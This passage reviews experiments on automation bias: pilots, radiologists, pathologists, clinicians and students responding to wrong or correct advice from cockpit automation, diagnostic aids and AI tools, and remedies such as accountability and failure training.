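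The best known of these experiments is reported in *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The participants were pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have largely replaced separate dials. According to Aviation Today, they made simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. When the automation falsely warned of an engine fire, every pilot responded by shutting down the engine, although the other indicators showed no sign of a fire.

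The pilots' response might be defensible, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, whereas a fire may destroy it. A pilot who weighed those risks might sensibly act on a warning that was probably true, and would not need supporting evidence.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that pilots in this experiment and a later one said they shut down the engine because they "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire. None of these indicators had been present. The researchers called this "phantom memory".

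The pilots evidently believed that they needed more than one sign before shutting down an engine, and thought they had seen more than one. It is less clear when the false memories formed. The pilots may have misread the displays at the time, or they may have filled in the usual signs of a fire when asked to explain their decision. Either way, a pilot's sincere account of having checked is weak evidence that the check took place. The same problem affects confidential incident reports, which depend on what people remember.

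Wrong advice may do more harm when it tells the pilot what to do. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this with aircraft icing in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane (the small horizontal surface at the tail) lose lift, and the two problems call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot who confuses them can turn a recoverable situation into a stall, in which the surface no longer produces enough lift.

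Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots whose display was wrong handled the icing worse than those with no aid. The harm was especially large with the command display and when the pilots did not know the type of icing.

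One explanation is that a pilot who reads on a status display that there is ice on the tailplane must still decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the aircraft is not behaving as it should. A pilot given a command doesn't have to make that decision. This would also explain why familiarity helped, since pilots who know how tailplane icing feels can compare the advice with what they know.

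In a 2007 experiment, Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots conflicting information about a fault. The pilots took longer to diagnose the fault, consulted more information and double-checked more of it. But under time pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Cockpits therefore need to show contradictions early enough for crews to investigate them.

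### What expertise changed

Expertise clearly improved performance on some of these tasks. The controllers in the 1982 study noticed altitude changes faster than students and missed fewer, and pilots who knew the type of icing were less affected by bad advice. Professionals know what to look for and what it means, but this knowledge does not necessarily make them check a machine more often when it seems to be working. In the experiments that tested this, they too missed more failures with automation than without it.

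Mosier goes further and argues that experience can work against pilots. A pilot who has made thousands of approaches can tell from the view outside whether the aircraft is in the right place. The screens of a modern cockpit take longer to read, because the same number can mean different things in different settings and the pilot has to check that all the readings agree. Designers make this harder when they present the data as pictures that seem to need only a glance. An experienced pilot may then see the pattern they expect instead of the one on display, as in Mosier's main example, phantom memory.

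It is plausible that experience made the fire decision worse, but the experiments do not establish it. Researchers would have to give the same false warning to pilots with little experience and find that fewer of them obeyed it. The students in Skitka's experiment followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions and the pilots all obeyed the fire warning, but the tasks were too different to compare. It is safer to conclude that experience did not prevent the error.

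In the 1998 experiment, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Other researchers have since tested whether making people accountable has the same effect.

### From the simulator to the cockpit

Nobody was in danger in these experiments, and real danger might make crews check more. But airline pilots mainly use simulators to practise emergencies, so they probably expect something to go wrong and may be more alert than on an ordinary flight.

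The automation also failed far more often than real equipment does. Skitka's aid, for example, was silent or wrong in 12 of 100 events. Pilots whose equipment has worked for years may therefore check it less than these participants did. The artificial danger and failure rate could distort the results in opposite directions, so nobody can use the percentages to predict how many failures an airline crew would miss. The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy, because the people with and without automation faced the same conditions.

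If the automation fails only once in an experiment, each pilot provides a single result, either catching the failure or missing it. If 80 per cent of pilots would catch it by hand and 50 per cent with automation, an experimenter would need about 40 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting even this large difference. Sarter and Schroeder had nine per group, though each flew many approaches. Airline pilots' time is expensive, so researchers often have to choose between realistic failure rates and precise results.

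Few researchers have repeated the classic experiments with airline pilots since 2020. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is the closest recent work. It compares how airline pilots detect masked problems when they fly by hand and when the automation flies. This is close to Bainbridge's concern about automation that hides faults, but it does not test whether a machine's constant reliability makes people stop checking. The evidence on that question still comes mostly from small experiments in the 1990s, and the best-known figures, 33 and 82 per cent, come from people who were not pilots.

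## Experiments with doctors who receive wrong computer advice

Doctors are in some ways easier to study than airline pilots. A radiologist normally looks at images and records a judgement, so an experimenter can supply old cases with known diagnoses and vary only the computer's advice. Hundreds of working clinicians have taken part in such experiments, many of them recently.

### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

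The early experiments used computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) for readers to check but did not assess whether they were cancer. The tool, the R2 ImageChecker M100, had marked about 90 per cent of cancers in an earlier evaluation. It also placed an average of two marks on each case, so readers saw many false alarms.

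In a British trial, 50 film readers had performed about the same with a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool as without it. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) examined what readers did when the tool missed a cancer. They selected 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and made sure that the tool had missed 20 of the cancers. It had left nine unmarked and marked the other 11 only in the wrong place. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the tool's output beside them. These readers did so badly that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard, and asked 19 other readers to judge them without the tool.

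| Type of case | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, falsely marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Missing an unmarked cancer is an omission error, and readers made many more of these errors with the tool than without it. They were told to study the films before looking at the tool's output, so they had a chance to find the cancer unprompted. Alberdi and his colleagues suggested that some readers searched less thoroughly when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed something doubtful but decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it, which would mean they used a detection aid to make a diagnosis.

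The evidence for commission errors was weak. False marks did not lead readers to recall more healthy women for further tests, perhaps because readers had seen so many false marks that they dismissed them easily.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the tool recalled fewer cases of every kind, including correctly marked cancers, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones, so reluctance probably explains only part of the gap for unmarked cancers. Six of the cancers may have been invisible on the films. Without those six, readers with the tool recalled 33 per cent of unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54 per cent.

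Readers may have had good reason to find a blank printout reassuring. In the trial's sets of cases, between 1 in 12 and 1 in 4 unmarked cases were cancers. In the experiment, 1 in 3 were, and the researchers had taken care to hide the change. Readers who relied on a blank printout were following a rule that had worked well until then, much as Moray and Inagaki's sensible operator would. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, but five of them said the tool had been more useful than before because it made fewer distracting marks.

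The researchers also re-examined the original trial. It had shown no overall effect, but they found gains and losses that varied with the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case, according to AuntMinnieEurope's coverage of a 2008 conference.

### The same test with current AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a commercial AI product and eye tracking. Ten readers from Britain's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and judged them again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Because the same people read the cases both times, differences between groups of readers cannot explain the fall.

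False prompts again did no harm. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers gave the all-clear more often with the AI (39 per cent) than without it (21 per cent). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided and only two did so with the AI. The AI had placed three prompts on it, but with suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 per cent. The low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have pursued the finding. But everyone read without the AI first, so the experiment cannot rule out that readers were less inclined to recall anyone the second time, for reasons unrelated to the AI.

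On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye tracking explained the mechanism. However, the difference is about one fixation every half minute, which seems too small to explain why detection nearly halved. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

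AI can also direct attention usefully. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI. They also gave more of their attention to suspicious areas, according to RSNA (2025), the radiology society that published the work. This is compatible with Taib's result, because readers who look where the AI points will do better when it points at the cancer and worse when it doesn't.

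### How far experience protected radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, though the researchers had made it up. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

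| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged over 15 years in practice according to RSNA, got more than twice as many of these cases right as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of them wrong. Moderate experience made very little difference.

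These falls overstate the harm done by wrong advice. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, nobody in the experiment read mammograms without AI, so the falls also include the loss of help from right advice. That help may have been considerable, since radiologists with very different experience scored almost the same when the advice was right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of collapsed lungs, also argues that junior doctors have the most to gain from a correct alert and the most to lose from a wrong one.

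*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a smaller experiment with radiology residents, also found that experience helped. The residents chose the right next step for 84.0 per cent of breast cases when a language model's risk estimate was right and 67.3 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell among residents early in their training but stayed about the same among advanced residents.

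The size of the error matters too. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms. They shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by a single category to make the errors plausible. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1 per cent of these cases, and in about 17 per cent when the AI also displayed a heat map of the areas behind its rating. But according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the heat-map session always came last, after the radiologists had already read the cases twice, so they may have improved at these cases regardless of the heat maps.

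### Treatment decisions and language models

Wrong advice can also affect how clinicians treat patients. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians across nine US states and published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. They handled three alone. In the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each cause, and in three of those six at least one score was potentially misleading.

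When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its scores made the right treatment decision 50 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for clinicians working without AI. Those who saw the scores chose to treat in 55 per cent of decisions where no treatment was needed, compared with 40 per cent without AI, and failed to treat in 41 per cent of decisions where treatment was needed, compared with 31 per cent without AI.

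Another group of clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. Before starting, they had to confirm that this message was not a judgement about the patient. Unnecessary treatment returned to 41 per cent, but missed treatment stayed at 42 per cent. Some clinicians seem to have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, much as Alberdi's readers may have interpreted an unmarked film. Hiding a machine's doubtful output may therefore not lead people to work as if they had no machine.

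Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. The experiment was too small to compare these groups reliably, but the difference is in the same direction as Dratsch's result.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For a randomly chosen half of them, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

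Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected scores only on the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not fully protect the physicians. Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial also had no group without advice, so part of the difference may be due to correct advice that the flawed-advice group did not get.

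Some of these errors may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. Doctors may find it hard to disregard a plausible opinion once they have read it. If so, neither removing the AI label nor replacing the AI with an equally fallible colleague would protect them.

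### Agreeing with a wrong machine

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the AI-assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, but this does not necessarily mean that the pathologist deferred to the AI.

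Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error, although more than three-quarters of the cases look like deference. Those 12 were about one in ten of the readings where the AI was wrong, and 0.2 per cent of all readings. The difference between apparent deference and harm probably arises because images that mislead an AI often mislead pathologists too, and many would have made the same mistake alone. To measure deference, a researcher needs to know what the doctor would have concluded without advice.

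In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They crossed an important threshold of 25 per cent to side with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The study reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, but that is a share of all assessments, including the many where the AI was right or the pathologist had already made a mistake. The rate must have been higher among assessments where the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make pathologists abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

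### Doctors who give good advice too little weight

Other experiments suggest that doctors rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. Measured against a standard set by five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, so most would have done better by copying it.

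The doctors did not copy the AI's estimates, and on average seeing them did not make the doctors more accurate. Distrust is not an obvious explanation, because only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. Seeing the AI's estimate still reduced the average distance between their own estimate and the AI's by about 18 per cent.

Doctors have also gained little from language models that outperformed them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 while others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A later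 trial of GPT-4 on patient-care tasks found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts are the most likely to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. This complicates the finding that experience protects doctors, because experts who discount all advice would accept fewer errors but also gain less from good advice. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists showed no sign of this loss, and did slightly better than the others when the advice was right. But nobody has established that experts in general can tell which advice to reject.

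Individuals also differ widely in how much AI helps them. In Agarwal's experiment, 48 per cent of radiologists improved with AI. A 2024 reanalysis by Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit. How well people know their own ability may be a better guide, though licences and references do not usually test this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which also found that people gave an AI too little weight, discusses evidence that among people of equal ability, those who judge their own accuracy correctly gain more from AI.

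### How the same doctor can do both

Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' estimates that explains how one person can rely on an AI too much and too little. It uses odds, meaning the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log odds + 0.26 × log strength of the AI's evidence

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the AI's estimate if the patient has the disease, divided by its probability if the patient doesn't. Someone who combined two independent opinions correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly its full weight and the AI's about a quarter. If a radiologist thinks the chance of disease is 50 per cent, and the AI supplies independent evidence of nine to one against it, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 10 per cent, but by this equation lowers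 it only to 36 per cent.

The other mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent when the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has the condition. A radiologist sees a shadow, recognises it as harmless and puts the chance of disease at 5 per cent. The AI has reacted to the same shadow and gives 30 per cent. Because that is above the usual one in ten, the radiologist takes it as new evidence of disease and moves to about 10 per cent. The estimate should have stayed at 5 per cent, because the radiologist had already considered the shadow. The radiologist has relied on the AI too much, even though its estimate received only a quarter of the weight.

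The results fit this account. AI advice helped when radiologists were unsure, or when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent. It did harm when radiologists were already confident that the condition was absent, or when the AI's prediction was uncertain. The benefits and harms cancelled out, so the average effect was close to zero.

Average accuracy can hide the fact that a doctor is rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor who gets 80 out of 100 cases right alone starts using an AI that gets 90 right. The AI is right in 15 of the 20 cases that the doctor would have got wrong, and wrong in 5 of the 80 that the doctor would have got right. If the doctor accepts its advice in 5 of the first group and all 5 of the second, the doctor still gets 80 cases right, so the AI appears to have had no effect. A doctor who accepted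 the advice only when it was right would have got 95.

Telling this doctor to trust the AI less would save up to five cases but risk losing the five that the AI had corrected, while telling the doctor to trust it more might gain up to ten. The doctor needs to know when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that until radiologists learn to combine the AI's opinion with their own better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate.

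### Artificial cases and absent patients

Half of Alberdi's cases were cancers, whereas well under 1% of women in ordinary screening have the disease. Readers who expect a lot of cancer may search harder than usual, and Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which readers' accuracy in tests poorly predicted their accuracy in the clinic. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, because both saw the same cases.

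Like the automation in the simulators, the advice was wrong unrealistically often. It was wrong in 30 per cent of Dratsch's main set and half of the cases in Qazi's flawed-advice group, compared with 2.3 per cent of readings in the lung pathology trial. Alberdi and Taib used mistakes that real products had made, which tend to occur on difficult images, whereas Dratsch and Qazi invented theirs. An invented error may be easier to spot than a real one, or involve a simple case that no real system would get wrong.

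No one could be harmed in these experiments. The clinicians in Jabbour's study completed an online survey of about 20 minutes for a $50 gift card, and they could not examine a patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Those steps might expose a wrong recommendation, though clinicians in a busy clinic may have little time for them.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied wholesale from a language model. It compared the notes of doctors who had the model's help with those of doctors who did not. A classification program could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. However, the analysis looked for a general change in what doctors wrote, so it would probably have missed a few doctors who accepted a wrong suggestion. The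 researchers did not plant any errors to test for this.

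## Simulated process plants and tests of remedies

Most of the experiments with pilots and doctors recorded what people decided, but not what they had checked first. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated process plant that hides every reading until the operator clicks on it, so the computer can log each check.

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails, and an alarm lights up. The operator has to identify the fault, choose the matching repair from a menu and control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair. Meanwhile the operator must write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so the operator always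 has other work to attend to. In most of the experiments, an automated aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm.

The researchers worked out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings, others needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings and two trial adjustments to the system. The researchers could then score participants on the share of these checks they made before ordering the repair. This provides the kind of norm that Moray and Inagaki had asked for, although it measures complete verification and ignores the time or effort each check takes. But participants had been told to check every diagnosis, so those who left one unchecked were at least going against their instructions.

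### Following a wrong diagnosis

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed results from 23 engineering students. The students learned to diagnose faults by hand in a four-hour session, then practised with a diagnostic aid and worked with it for 100 minutes. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, raised no alarm for two, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. Seventeen students (74 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair.

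The students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had already been checking less during the first nine faults, when the aid was always right. They opened an average of 49 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 per cent for those who later caught the error. A test based only on outcomes would have shown no difference between the two groups until the aid failed.

In another Berlin study with a very similar task, only 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The two figures differ too much for either to be a useful estimate of how often operators in general would do so.

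Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, added a group without an aid. Of their 56 engineering students, 42 worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 diagnosed every fault themselves. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and wrong about the nineteenth. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

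These students kept up their checks, opening about 93 per cent of the necessary readings throughout. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like learning to work efficiently than complacency. They skipped checks mainly where checking was laborious, completing 98 per cent of the checks for the simplest faults and 91 per cent for the hardest. This fits the explanation that people accept a machine's answer partly to save effort.

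The aid still improved the students' results overall. Those with the aid got almost all of the first 18 faults right at the first attempt, compared with about 91 per cent for those without it. That is an average gain of about 1.6 faults per student, against a loss of about 0.4 on the nineteenth. The aid would have done more harm than good only if a wrong repair on the nineteenth fault was at least four or five times as serious as one on the others.

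### Looking without seeing

Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it but still ordered the wrong repair.

The log showed that while the aid was right, students who later caught the error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When the aid was wrong, only those who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading. If the others had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, they would probably have paused over it too. Manzey and colleagues suggested that these students had checked the readings without taking in what they saw, and called this effect "looking-but-not-seeing".

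To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not give a clear reason for following it.

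By comparison, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling their readings. The difference is striking, but it is based on five people. Some of them may also have read the flow correctly and misremembered it after committing to the repair, as may have happened with the pilots' phantom memories of an engine fire. The timing evidence from the first experiment makes this less likely because it does not depend on memory.

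*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the second experiment, reports that students had to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand before they could take part. The researchers also warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them always to cross-check it, so poor training is not a good explanation of the results.

Operators can look at a reading without taking it in, which limits how well logs measure checking. A skipped reading is good evidence of an incomplete check, but a log showing that the operator opened every reading establishes only that the information was in front of them. Among the people who made the error, 11 of 18 in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 5 of 11 in their second and about one in five in Bahner's would have looked diligent to someone auditing the logs.

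### The first failure and later ones

Bahner's experiment provides some of the clearest evidence for the first-failure effect, which the attention model predicts. Some of the students had trained with an aid that never failed and had only been warned that it might. The first time the aid raised no alarm for a fault, 80 per cent of them missed the fault. The second time, 22 per cent did.

Those students had also had more practice by then, which could explain part of their improvement. But practice is probably not the main reason, because another group had the same extra practice between the two failures and did not improve. That group had already experienced missing alarms in training, and missed 18 per cent both times. With about ten students in each group, these percentages are very rough.

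Manzey and colleagues asked some of their students at intervals how much they trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. It fell less after the second wrong diagnosis. Yet checking did not decline as trust recovered. Students who had met a failure at the start opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings for the rest of the session, compared with 92 per cent for those who had not. How much people say they trust a machine may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they check it.

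The evidence is weaker for another prediction of the theory, that a longer run of success makes the first failure harder to catch. Of the students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 out of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 out of 22 did so after 20. This difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and small enough to be chance. The students using Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic aid were also hardly quicker to notice its second failure than its first. It seems fairly safe to say that experiencing a failure makes people more careful, but it is much less clear how many successes it takes to make them careless. Twenty correct diagnoses in two hours may be too few to show an effect that builds up over years of work.

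### When the machine does more of the job

Christopher Wickens, a human-factors researcher, compares heavily automated systems to tall trees, which fall harder. In what he calls the "lumberjack effect," a higher degree of automation helps people more when it works but leaves them less able to cope when it fails.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment on a simulated robot arm like those astronauts operate. Some participants steered the arm by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and others watched an autopilot follow the line. After the participants had practiced for hours and completed six trials in which the system worked correctly, it received the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot group had benefited most from automation in the normal trials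 but did worst in the failure. The group with only the guidance line had benefited somewhat in the normal trials and did little worse than the manual group in the failure.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues also varied the degree of automation, and its results were less clear. One version of the aid only gave a diagnosis, a second also listed the actions to take, and a third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis.

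| What the aid did | Average time to the correct repair order | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried out the actions | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The third group were faster partly because they spent less time verifying. On the hardest faults they tended to skip the trial adjustments, perhaps because they were used to the aid doing that sort of work. When the researchers took the aid away, the other two groups controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, while the third group did slightly worse. This is a small instance of deskilling, or at least of failure to develop the skill that the aid had taken over, after two hours of automation. The third group's ability to diagnose faults did not suffer, presumably because they had still been checking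 diagnoses, and they followed the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others.

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis published in 2014. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently two things rise or fall together. With more automation, performance tended to be better while the automation worked (0.51) and worse when people had to take over from it (−0.34). The harm was most likely once the automation selected a response as well as describing the situation, which agrees with Sarter and Schroeder's results on icing displays. However, only nine of the experiments measured how well people took over, and most participants in the meta-analysis were students.

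### Nuclear plant operators

Whether the trade-off holds for professionals is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. As their title indicates, they did not find it. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes the series of studies that led them to doubt the idea. The research programme at Halden in Norway had been running simulator studies of automation since at least 1997.

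Defenders of the trade-off answered with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. The distinction in the title is fair. According to the theory, automation that helps more in normal running also does more harm when it fails, so an experiment can test the theory only if the higher degree of automation clearly helps in normal running. Without that benefit, the theory gives little reason to expect more harm when the automation fails.

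Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that a complex plant differs from a laboratory task in kind, not just in degree. They doubt that anyone can deduce how operators will perform in a complex plant from laboratory experiments, and would prefer to build up knowledge by studying the complex setting itself. This seems a good reason to be cautious about the size of effects, but a less persuasive reason to expect no effect, since pilots and controllers with years of experience have shown complacency in fairly realistic simulators.

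Studies of licensed operators are scarce because few people can take part in them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists two sources of data on these operators: experiments at Halden and a database of training exercises. For data on novices, it draws on laboratory studies outside the nuclear industry. The dispute over the degree of automation also does not settle how many licensed operators would accept a wrong diagnosis from an aid that had always been right. The Berlin figures come from students with a few days' experience of an imaginary plant, who had no colleagues to ask and no career at stake.

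### Practice, warnings and a second person

More practice and a warning are the easiest remedies to provide, but neither worked well in the experiments reviewed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The Berlin results support this, since all the students had been warned. People who have been warned know that the machine may fail at some point, but every correct diagnosis gives them a reason to think that it will not fail this time.

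Training may still help somewhat. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Perhaps a lesson can change how people treat advice but can't keep them watching for problems that trigger no alert.

The same experiment compared students working alone with students in pairs, and the pairs made both kinds of error just as often. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tested 48 airline pilots in a simulator, some alone and some with another pilot. Crews were as prone to automation bias as single pilots. Neither training about the bias nor display prompts to verify the automation's information made a difference.

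This result is disappointing for a profession that depends on two people checking each other. If two pilots each miss 40 per cent of failures and check independently, both should miss the same failure only 16 per cent of the time. A sample of 48 could have hidden a modest benefit from the second pilot, but not one that large. The second pilot adds much less if both look at the same display, have had the same good experience with the machine and assume that the other is watching. A second person would probably help more if they used different information, or reached their own conclusion before hearing the first person's.

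### Making people answer for the result

Holding people accountable has worked better. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some of 181 participants, none of them pilots, that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than the other participants.

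This supports the idea that shared responsibility is one source of automation bias, as does the earlier finding that pilots who felt more accountable checked more. But the pilots' result was only a correlation, and conscientiousness may have made some pilots both feel more accountable and check more. The experiment with non-pilots avoids that problem, but it lasted a single session and was followed by an interview. In most jobs, nobody asks about a decision unless something goes wrong, and with a reliable machine that might not happen for years. It is much less certain that a general sense of responsibility works as well as a scheduled interview.

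### Meeting failures in training

The most promising training lets people see the automation fail. Bahner and her colleagues gave half their students an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. To make sure the students noticed these misses, the researchers had them record every fault and told them afterwards how they had done.

The training helped students only with the kind of failure they had met, an alarm that did not sound. They opened about 19 readings a minute while the system seemed to be running normally, compared with 14 for students who had only received a warning. When an alarm first failed to sound in the test, 18 per cent of the trained students missed the fault, against 80 per cent of those who were only warned. But the trained students checked the aid's diagnoses no more closely than the others did, and followed the wrong diagnosis about as often. In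 an earlier study by the Berlin group, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

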